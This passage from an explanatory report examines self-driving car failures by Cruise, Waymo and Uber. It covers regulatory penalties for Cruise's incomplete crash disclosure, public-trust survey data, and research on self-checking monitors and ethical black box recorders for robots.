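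The law firm concluded that Cruise had not intentionally deceived regulators but that its first disclosures were inadequate. The firm's reasons, quoted in Fortune (2024), included poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The finding about intent deserves some doubt because Cruise and General Motors were the lawyers' clients, the lawyers did not interview any regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The lawyers therefore relied mainly on employees' memories and internal messages. Their findings are more convincing on points that embarrassed their clients, such as the number of employees who already knew.

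### What the omission cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations elsewhere and recalled its vehicles nationwide. Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* reported that the company dismissed nine executives. Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

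In December, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for giving the agency incomplete information and making misleading public comments about its dealings with the agency. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but in June 2024 the commission set the penalty at $112,500, the maximum for the violation. The sum was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had failed to give a full account, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. Cruise also agreed to send the commission reports of its collisions in California (Carrier Management, 2024). Its permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, according to NBC Bay Area. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

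Federal authorities penalised Cruise for the same omission. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened inquiries by January 2024. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

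None of these fines would have been a lasting problem for a company of Cruise's size. The settlement with the pedestrian was about 70 times the state penalty, and the suspension stopped Cruise's entire driverless service in California. A company deciding whether to disclose a damaging fact therefore has much more reason to worry about its permit than about the fine.

Engineers could correct how the software responded to a collision, but a software update could not give regulators a reason to believe Cruise's next report. The omission added doubts about the company's integrity to those the dragging had raised about the taxi's ability. Doubts about integrity are harder to contain, because regulators depend on the company for much of what they know about its cars, including whether a repair has worked.

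### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

Every US state requires traffic to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless taxi from Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo driving around such a bus. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the taxi had stopped beside the bus, then steered around its front while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

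The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in roughly the first three months of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six cases. NHTSA thought there had probably been more, because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo said that nobody had been injured.

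Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta case had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. In December 2025, it gave a different explanation for the wider problem when it filed a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 automated driving systems. According to the filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct public buses and school buses. The software could therefore treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drive it on before the lights had stopped flashing.

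This explanation is useful because it identifies a general rule that gave the wrong result in a particular situation. The error is a design failure in Tolmeijer and colleagues' terms. The two explanations may both be true, but of different incidents.

Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying the company believed the cars now performed better than human drivers "in this important area". He also cited Waymo's record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but an average over all driving is poor evidence of how the cars behave around stopped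 school buses.

Austin's school district did not accept the assurance, and on 20 November it asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The request was a good example of calibrated distrust because it covered only the hours when school buses were picking up or dropping off children. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused and had received its twentieth citation by 1 December, two weeks after the update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

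The known cause of the next failure involved a remote worker's answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent the company's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from NTSB, which had opened its own investigation.

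Blaming only the agent would make her another moral crumple zone, because Waymo decided what she would see, how long she would have to answer, and whether one wrong answer could send a car past a stop arm that its own cameras might have detected. Her answer looks like the whole cause because the car had stopped correctly and asked a sensible question. NTSB's preliminary findings leave open the questions about Waymo's decisions, but they suggest that correcting the software's rule about obstruction could not have solved the whole problem, because the car moved off for a different reason.

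On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo's completion date for the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will assess the remedy and, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, try to identify what caused the later incidents.

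This reflects badly on Waymo, but it does not prove that the update was useless. About three months passed between the first affected software release and the update, and almost a year between the update and the inquiry. If cars had illegally passed 20 buses in the first three months and 40 in the next twelve, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had halved. School districts may also have looked harder for violations once the problem was in the news. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update. Even halving the rate would be a poor result for a recall, because the law requires a car to stop every time.

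Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the later changes may have worked where the November update did not. But the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because police or schools have to record a violation before a citation can follow.

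Human drivers commit these violations too. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus in the January incident. If NHTSA or Waymo published violation rates for Waymo cars and human drivers, the public could see whether Peña's comparison was correct. Until then, the district has good reason to trust its own count over the company's assurance, especially since the violations continued after Waymo said it had dealt with them.

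### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of disclosure

NTSB used sensor logs to reconstruct the output of Uber's software at intervals of a fraction of a second, and simulations could then test whether another design would have avoided the crash. None of the investigations into the three companies collected comparable data on trust. They record what regulators, prosecutors and a school district did, but each of these had reasons to act besides how much it trusted the company.

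Cruise left out the worst part of its crash and lost its permit, while Waymo filed a voluntary recall and kept running. Disclosure may not have affected these outcomes, because any of three other differences could explain them. Cruise's taxi had seriously injured somebody, while Waymo reported no injuries around school buses. The companies also faced different authorities, and Waymo had a stronger safety record.

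The order of events gives slightly better evidence. Arizona suspended Uber's testing about two months before NTSB released its first findings, so the governor cannot have been reacting to them. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit, it accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. That omission very probably contributed to the decision, but nobody knows whether the DMV would have suspended the permit anyway if Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first day.

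Companies also tend to explain a failure and repair it at about the same time, so any recovery in trust could come from either. Waymo's recall is a partial exception, because the company finished updating the cars in mid-November and announced the recall in early December. If Austin's passengers had booked fewer rides in the week of the announcement, the update would be a very unlikely cause. But the district also reported its twentieth citation that week, and NHTSA expanded its inquiry, so the effect of Waymo's own disclosure would still be hard to separate from theirs.

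Bookings would not measure much of the effect on trust in any case, because the people in danger in all three cases were outside the vehicle and had not chosen to rely on it. A Waymo passenger could read the recall filing and reasonably feel as safe in the back seat as before. A parent in Austin who has never taken a driverless taxi might reasonably want them off the road at 8 in the morning, and her view would show up in an opinion poll but not in the number of rides.

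## Public trust before and after publicised failures

Opinion polls include people who never ride in an automated vehicle. AAA, a federation of American motor clubs, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. It ran one survey about three months before the Tempe crash and another a few weeks after it.

### AAA's surveys and the Tempe crash

AAA asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle or would trust one.

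| Survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Sample (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | | |
| December 2017 | 63% | | |
| April 2018, after Tempe | 73% | 20% | |
| January 2019 | 71% | | 1,008 (±4 points) |
| January 2020, new method | | 12% | 1,301 (±4 points) |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | | 949 (±4.3 points) |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | |
| January 2025 | About 60% | 13% | 888 (±4.4 points) |

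Korosec reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) that fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 percentage points between December 2017 and April 2018. If both surveys had a margin of error of 4 points, the difference had a margin of nearly 6, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise. Attitudes changed most among younger drivers. According to MIT Technology Review, the share of millennials unwilling to ride in a self-driving car rose from 49% to 64%.

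It is less certain that the Tempe crash caused the rise. The Day's *Discomfort with self-driving cars ebbs in latest AAA survey* reports that fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, so fear changed more before the crash than after it. The December figure is also an outlier among the first five, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal. And more than one accident was in the news, since AAA (2019) refers to "high-profile incidents involving fatalities".

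AAA's explanation of public distrust became more cautious over time. In May 2018, its director of automotive engineering, Greg Brannon, said any incident was likely to shake consumer trust (CBS News, *Distrust In Self-Driving Cars On The Rise After Crashes, AAA Says*). By early 2019, he found it hard to say why fear had changed so little over the years, and suggested the attention given to incidents and a fear of the unknown as possible reasons.

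The survey dates also limit what the series can show about the effect of explanations. AAA's April survey came before the NTSB had published anything about the cause. By January 2019, the public could have read that the car had detected Herzberg and not slowed, and Uber had returned to the road with changed software. Fear was 71%, practically the same as in April. The NTSB published its full findings in November 2019, and AAA ran its next survey two months later. But AAA had replaced telephone interviews with a mostly online panel, and it warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The series therefore cannot reliably show whether the NTSB's findings affected public fear.

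The fall in trust from 20% to 12% across that break may not reflect a real change. In 2020, 28% of drivers said they were unsure how they felt about the cars, whereas in 2018, by subtraction, only 7% neither feared nor trusted them.

In the 2020 survey, people most often wanted to know more about who would be legally responsible for crashes (57%), while 44% wanted easily understood information about how the cars would work. A human backup driver would make 69% feel safer. Uber's test car in Tempe had one, which suggests that many respondents either had not absorbed the NTSB's findings about complacency or did not think they applied elsewhere.

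### Cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh

In an April 2018 AAA survey, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle (*AAA's American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips (2018)*). Most questions about riding in a self-driving car don't cover the danger to people outside it, such as Herzberg.

Bike Pittsburgh, a local group that campaigns for cycling and walking, surveyed people who already shared their streets with test cars. Its first survey, published in March 2017, received 1,119 responses, and its second, described in *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), received 795. About 60% of respondents to the second survey said Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with automated vehicles. Another 37% said it had made their opinion more negative, and nearly 3% said more positive.

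Yet respondents in 2019 felt slightly safer around automated vehicles than those in 2017, and in both years respondents felt safer around automated vehicles than around human drivers. Experience may have offset the effect of the crash, since the share who had cycled near an automated vehicle rose from 35% to 53%. The difference could also come from who answered. Bike Pittsburgh recruited through its website, email list and news articles, and nearly half the respondents in 2019 said they were members. A margin of error would mean little for such a sample. The 37% figure is also less reliable because it depends on people remembering what they thought before the crash.

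The written comments are more informative than the percentages. Many respondents still thought well of the technology but had come to distrust Uber. One blamed the human driver and Uber's "poor processes", and so thought worse of the company but no worse of automated vehicles. In Weiner's terms, this person attributed the crash to a cause that Uber could have controlled and that other companies might not share. Others objected to how Uber behaved afterwards. Two of the published comments accuse it of darkening or doctoring the video. The NTSB found that the street was better lit than it looked in the footage, but this does not prove that anyone altered the video.

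Another respondent had not cared much at first, thinking that a first death was inevitable, but wanted tighter regulation after learning that "the vehicle DID notice the pedestrian and did nothing". Knowing more about the cause reasonably lowered this respondent's trust, because a car that detects a pedestrian and keeps going has a worse fault than one that could not have detected her. One comment can't show how common this reaction was.

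### Cruise, Waymo and the national trend

The largest increase in fear in AAA's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68%, according to CBT News' *AAA survey reveals most drivers are fearful of autonomous vehicles*. AAA carried out the 2023 survey in January, more than eight months before a Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. In the first survey published after that crash, the share was 66%, which gives no sign that the crash increased fear. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reports the 66% as a failure to recover from the previous year's jump.

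People in San Francisco may still have reacted strongly. A national sample of about 950 people would include only two or three of the city's residents, so opinion there could have fallen sharply without noticeably changing the national result.

A second national survey series covers each level of automation separately. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses yearly samples of 1,804 to 2,218 people. They watched a video about the levels, then said how much they would trust each one "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". The analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the information. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated trains also rose, but comfort with robotaxis fell. In 2025, 80.6%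 of drivers were extremely or very concerned that a Level 5 vehicle would malfunction, compared with 47.2% for Level 2.

The Foundation's researchers suggest that news of robotaxi failures, including driving past stopped school buses, may have contributed to the doubts. The school bus incidents are an unlikely cause, because the Foundation runs its survey around July and August, and the Atlanta case became public in September 2025, after most or all of the responses had been collected.

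Studies in this area rarely survey the same people years apart, but 316 drivers took part in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Among them, the share who said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or 5 vehicle fell from 34% to 25%. These drivers are not a representative group, and the full yearly samples show no significant trend in this preference. Even a clear decline over five years would be hard to attribute to any one crash.

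Several surveys followed Waymo's recall of December 2025, but none had a matching survey from shortly before it, so they can't show whether the recall changed people's views. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents in a poll for a safety campaign were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a finding by Cox Automotive, an automotive services company, that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis. The questions differ, and a person could be both concerned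 about driverless cars and open to riding in one.

### People who have ridden in a robotaxi

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Only 5% of the sample, or roughly 250 people, had ridden in one, so the figure for riders has a margin of error of at least 6 points, but the 35-point gap between the groups is still very large.

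Of the riders Cox surveyed, 83% said their view of automated vehicles improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). However, Cox found that 18% of Americans had taken such a ride, while Pew's survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 found about 7%, as Batur and Pendyala report in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*. Cox may have reached an unusual group of people, or some of them may have understood the question differently.

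People who are afraid of robotaxis don't book them, and this self-selection alone could produce Pew's result. The table applies Pew's percentages to 1,000 adults.

| | Extremely or very comfortable | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Have not ridden | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

If riding never changes anyone's mind, then 20 of the 68 people who were already comfortable chose to ride (29%), as did 30 of the 932 others (3%). Pew would therefore find exactly this gap if rides had no effect and comfortable people were about nine times as likely to take one.

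Riding also varied with education and age. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, against 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those aged 65 and over. Younger, richer and better-educated people were also more comfortable with automated vehicles in general, although some of that comfort could come from riding. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service.

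Riding probably has an effect, and Cox's 83% is some evidence for it. A fairer test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later question all of them, including those who declined.

Even if riding does increase trust, that trust may be poorly founded. If robotaxis injured someone once every million miles, a passenger who rode 100 miles would have a 99.99% chance of seeing no injury. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, her chance would still be 99.9%. She can learn a good deal about the braking and the route from a smooth journey, but almost nothing about how the car responds to a child beside a school bus.

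### What a drop after a crash leaves open

When fear rises after a fatal crash, respondents have heard about the death, seen any television footage and perhaps read a theory about the cause. AAA's figures combine the effects of all of these. To measure how an explanation would have affected fear, researchers would need a comparable group who heard about the crash at the same time but learned something different about it.

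A survey can create such groups by randomly giving respondents different accounts of the same crash. For the Tempe crash, some might read only that the car hit Herzberg. A second group would also read that its software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a third would also read that Uber had since changed this. Another version could add the company's safety record. The best question to ask afterwards is where people expect the car to fail, rather than how much they trust it. People who understood the cause should worry more about a pedestrian in the middle of the block than about one at a crosswalk, and should worry somewhat less if they believe the problem was fixed.

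The Uber and Cruise vehicles both did something wrong, so public anger at them does not show that people blame automated vehicles for crashes they did not cause. An experiment could test this by describing a collision in which another driver runs a red light, and varying only whether a person or a computer was driving the car that got hit. If respondents held the computer more responsible than the person, the difference could not be due to how the car was driven.

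None of the surveys described in this section varied this information, so none isolates the effect of publishing an investigation. Their results are equally consistent with several possible effects. An early and honest account of the Tempe crash might have kept the share of respondents who were afraid at 63% by showing that the fault was Uber's own. It might also have pushed that share above 73%, because the truth about the software and the missing safety department was worse than the first reports.

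A smaller rise in fear would not necessarily have been better. People who were unafraid of Uber's test cars in December 2017 trusted a system that could not predict the path of someone crossing mid-block. Some additional fear made their trust better calibrated, at least towards Uber. AAA asked about fully self-driving vehicles in general, so the answers can't separate this warranted fear from an unwarranted fear of every other company's cars.

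### Why public fear is a poor guide to reliance

Most respondents have never had the chance to rely on an automated vehicle, so they are predicting how they would respond to one. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 53% of drivers in AAA's 2025 survey said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The remaining 47% is far larger than the share who have ridden in one in any of the rider surveys, since use also depends on price, waiting times and whether there is a service nearby.

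People who operate automation can become complacent about it even when the public fears it. In the same year that AAA found between 63% and 78% of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car, Uber's supervisors caught safety drivers using their phones in moving test cars.

Drivers' trust in Level 2 systems does not always match how they use them. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's surveys trust Level 2 more than any other level, yet the Foundation cites studies in which drivers often switched these systems off or stopped using them, and another in which some did other things while the system was on. Rising trust in Level 2 is also not necessarily good. AAA found that 22% of Americans expect systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*.

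Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents felt comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, but roughly a quarter said they would step out in front of one more readily than in front of a human driver, because they trusted that its makers had programmed it to stop. In Pittsburgh, some cyclists said they rode more carefully near the test cars, and others admitted to testing how the cars would react.

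## Establishing the cause: diagnosis, recorders and accident investigation for robots

Soon after the Tempe crash, Leilani Gilpin gave a talk about her doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*. She thought Uber's car could not have detected Elaine Herzberg in time to swerve, but said her group had not fully tested this. She had little evidence beyond a video, the car's approximate speed and the place where Herzberg crossed. Her view was reasonable given that evidence, but it was wrong. The NTSB, which had the car's logs, found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. In the same talk, Gilpin complained that researchers could not get data from real accidents.

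An explanation of a failure can be no better than the investigation behind it. Researchers have tried to improve these investigations with software that machines run to check themselves for faults, data recorders, and methods for investigators.

### Subsystems that check each other

A self-driving car has separate subsystems for recognising objects, measuring distances and controlling its movement. If one makes an error, the others may hold evidence of it. To use this evidence, Gilpin (2023) proposes in *Accountability Layers* that such machines be arranged in layers. Each subsystem gives reasons for its output, and a higher layer combines these reasons into an account of what the whole system did.

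Gilpin had already built a version of this for her thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020). It works in three steps:

1. Software translates each subsystem's output into simple statements in a shared language, such as "this object is large".
2. A *reasonableness monitor* around each subsystem tests these statements against common-sense rules. It passes on a judgement, "reasonable" or "unreasonable", along with the reasons for it.
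3. A *synthesizer* compares the judgements. It settles any conflict with a ranked list of priorities, which puts passengers' safety first, ahead of whether they feel safe, their comfort and the efficiency of the route. (Gilpin implemented only the first priority.)

One early monitor rejected a report that a mailbox was crossing the street, because a mailbox cannot move on its own. It accepted the report after Gilpin's group added that there was a hurricane, because a hurricane can push heavy objects. A monitor depends on the facts and rules it is given, and accidents often involve something nobody wrote a rule for. If the Uber designers who overlooked jaywalking had also written the common-sense rules, a monitor might have rejected a correct report that Herzberg was crossing the road as unreasonable.

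### When camera and lidar disagree

Gilpin tried the method on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The camera software kept changing its classification of an object that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had detected clearly. The table summarises each subsystem's output and its monitor's assessment of that output.

| Subsystem | Report | Monitor's judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
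| Camera | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, all in the same place | Unreasonable | Discount this report |
| Lidar | A large object moving across the street | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Braking, steering and power | The car has been moving fast and straight for 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The synthesizer has to choose between avoiding the object and proceeding. Under Gilpin's rule, passengers are safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction from one moment to the next and no object threatens it at either moment. An object *x* is a threat at moment *s* if it is moving, near and large:

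threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ near(*x*, *s*) ∧ large(*x*, *s*)

The lidar's object meets all three conditions, so the synthesizer gives the lidar's report priority. It discounts the camera's labels but still counts the camera's detection as evidence that something is there. It recommends that the car "veer and slow down", because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly.

The rule is about passengers and does not cover some people outside the car. By its definition, somebody lying still in the road is not a threat because they are not moving. The Cruise crash later showed how much that case matters.

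Gilpin also had to create much of the conflict by hand. The simulator could not show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length, and she entered the camera's changing labels directly. The result shows that the rules can settle such a conflict, but not that the software would have recognised it from real camera images.

The explanation from Gilpin's system is plausible, but the NTSB found a different cause. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and so failed to predict her path. Gilpin's simplified car had no monitor for path prediction. The system's output would have been a useful warning during the drive, but an engineer who read that the vision system was inconsistent would probably start by improving the vision system, which would leave the most important fault in place.

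### How well the monitors caught planted errors

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public set of recordings from self-driving cars in Boston and Singapore. She took a small version with 18,538 labelled objects and planted errors in half the objects in each frame, either changing the label or altering the size by up to two standard deviations. When she relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, for example, the software flagged the cone as too tall. The table gives averages over ten runs.

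| How the software settled conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reported every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| It always preferred one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| It put safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so these appear to be shares of all objects. Half the objects contained errors, so the safety-first version missed about 3.4% of the errors (1.7 ÷ 50) and raised false alarms on about 9.6% of the correct objects (4.8 ÷ 50).

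A working car should mislabel far fewer than half of the objects it detects, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If it mislabeled 1 object in 100, there would be 100 errors among 10,000 objects. At the same rates, the software would catch about 97 of them but also raise about 950 false alarms, so only one alarm in eleven would be genuine. A car that reacted to every alarm could be dangerous. The method may be better suited to investigating crashes, because an investigator has time to check each alarm. Gilpin also made the planted errors hard to spot, and reports that false alarms and misses approached zero when the errors were much larger.

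Many perception systems use deep neural networks, which learn from examples. Gilpin pointed out in her talk that these networks give no human-readable reasons for their output. A monitor avoids this problem by checking whether the output is plausible. It can explain why a moving mailbox is implausible, but not why the network reported one. It can also miss an error that looks plausible, such as a child labelled as a short adult.

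Even readable statements involve choices that can hide a fault. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, note that continuous sensor readings can be turned into statements for a machine to reason with in many ways. In Gilpin's system, for example, somebody has to choose what distance counts as "near", and the system does not classify an object just beyond that distance as a threat.

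In her 2023 paper, Gilpin writes that when a machine's explanation is wrong, people have no way to correct it as they would correct one another. She suggests adding layers to annotate explanations and state how confident the system is in them. The paper is a short statement of aims and reports no test of these layers.

### A flight recorder for robots

Software and human investigators both need data from before the failure. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an *ethical black box* because they considered it unethical to deploy a robot without one. They also argued that robots would be unlikely to win public trust without the transparency it offers, but the abstract offers no evidence for this prediction.

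Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted a standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. Each recorder would hold one record describing the robot and the person responsible for it, another listing how many data records it holds and their dates, and then the data records themselves. These can include:

- the motor positions that the software requested and those the motors reached
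- readings from touch, infrared, movement and temperature sensors
- camera pictures and sound clips
- users' commands and the robot's replies
- battery level and WiFi connection
- the robot's decisions, with reasons for them

The suggested default is to record data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. The recorder would log commands whenever they occur and store everything as text, with a four-character label for each field. The table shows a shortened version of the draft's example, from a small wheeled robot.

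| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of right wheel |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Reading from infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
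| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

All these entries describe the same moment, so an investigator can compare them. Sensors 6 and 7 gave higher readings than the robot's other six infrared sensors, the software registered an obstacle, and the robot turned. The checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the record, and a mismatch shows that something has damaged the data. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which offers little protection against deliberate editing because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new checksum.

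The draft's examples contain a few slips. The infrared field allows only whole numbers up to 999, but the sample readings are decimals. In a sample log, a command timed at 27 seconds past the minute appears after a reading at 38 seconds. These are easy to correct in a first draft, but such slips would be serious in a real log because investigators depend on the order of events.

Like a flight recorder, the ethical black box keeps time-stamped data and overwrites the oldest records when its storage is full. It only receives data, so it should not affect how the robot works. The researchers would like robots to use the log to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?", but they note that this would break the receive-only rule. Flight recorders on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 measurements and typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data in a rugged unit. The draft for robots sets no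 minimum recording period and does not specify hardware, so the recorder could be software alone.

An aircraft's recorder usually stops soon after a crash, but a household robot may keep working for hours after its owner falls, which could erase the evidence. One of the draft's examples has a recorder containing 400 records. If that were its full capacity and it wrote one record every two seconds, it would overwrite the fall after about 13 minutes. The draft has no rule for preserving the log after an accident.

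### What a log can leave out

Makers could comply with the draft and still record very little. Only the basic details in a data record, such as the times and the checksum, are compulsory. Motor positions, sensor readings and decisions are optional, and a maker that records decisions can leave out the reasons. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its design practices and notes that it is hard to decide what such a recorder should collect.

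A recorder can also miss the decisive event if it records too infrequently. A box that falls from a height of 1.5 metres hits the floor in about 0.55 seconds, so a recorder that makes one record every two seconds has only about a 28% chance of making one during the fall. More frequent recording needs more storage. A camera picture in the draft's sample log takes up 307,200 bytes, so saving one every ten seconds would fill about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and saving ten every second would fill about 265 gigabytes a day.

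A complete log can still support a false explanation, because it records the software's decisions but not whether they were correct. If the warehouse robot had carried a recorder when it brought the wrong box, the log might have shown the decision "label matches order". An investigator would need the scanner's image to discover the glare, and a camera taking a picture every ten seconds would probably miss it. She could still scan the same box with the lamp on and then off. Most robots survive their failures, so investigators can often repeat the event, which is seldom possible after an air crash.

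Commercial secrecy is a problem even when a robot uses an open format. The draft allows up to 9,999 decision codes and lets the manufacturer or operator choose their meanings, so an outsider may not know what "0020" means. Gilpin described the same difficulty with ordinary cars, whose internal messages use codes that differ by make and model. Her group had to reverse-engineer the codes for a Toyota Prius. A standard could solve much of this by requiring makers to tell investigators what the codes mean, without making them publish the robot's software.

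Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful data may also be the most intimate. A camera or microphone in a home records visitors as well as the owner, even when nothing goes wrong. The draft standard covers only the data and its format, as Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) explains, so it does not specify who may read the log or for what purpose. Keeping only recent data helps, but it also means that the recorder overwrites data from an accident sooner.

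### Investigating without blame

Even a perfect log would not show why a manager chose a procedure or why a user ignored a warning. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, therefore combine the recorder with a method human investigators can use to analyse an incident afterwards. Their approach draws on aviation, where investigators look for weaknesses at every level, from equipment and training to management and regulation. An accident happens when these weaknesses combine so that no safeguard stops it.

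Aviation also provides the no-blame principle. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in *Annex 13* (2024). These rules make prevention the sole objective and exclude apportioning blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that proceedings to establish blame must be separate from the investigation. The rules also call for a preliminary report within 30 days (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*).

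Safety investigations are kept separate from punishment because a mechanic who expects to lose her job for admitting a mistake may keep quiet, and the next aircraft may then have the same fault. Winfield and colleagues note that some aviation rules prohibit using information collected in a major safety investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

The no-blame principle is hard to reconcile with one of the original arguments for the recorder. Winfield and Jirotka wrote that the recorder would be essential for establishing accountability and responsibility, which a no-blame investigation deliberately leaves to others. One solution is to protect what witnesses tell safety investigators but allow courts to obtain the log. This seems sensible, because the threat of punishment may change what a witness says but cannot change data already recorded. The threat could still affect what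 makers choose to record in future. A company that fears lawsuits has an incentive to omit its robot's reasons for decisions, as the draft allows, so a standard would have to make the important fields compulsory.

### An invented fall at home

Winfield and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional woman, Rose, who lives in a retirement complex with an assistance robot. She climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, falls, and is too weak to call out loudly. The robot should raise the alarm but doesn't. A neighbour, Barbara, eventually finds her, and a paramedic sees the robot wandering, apparently without purpose.

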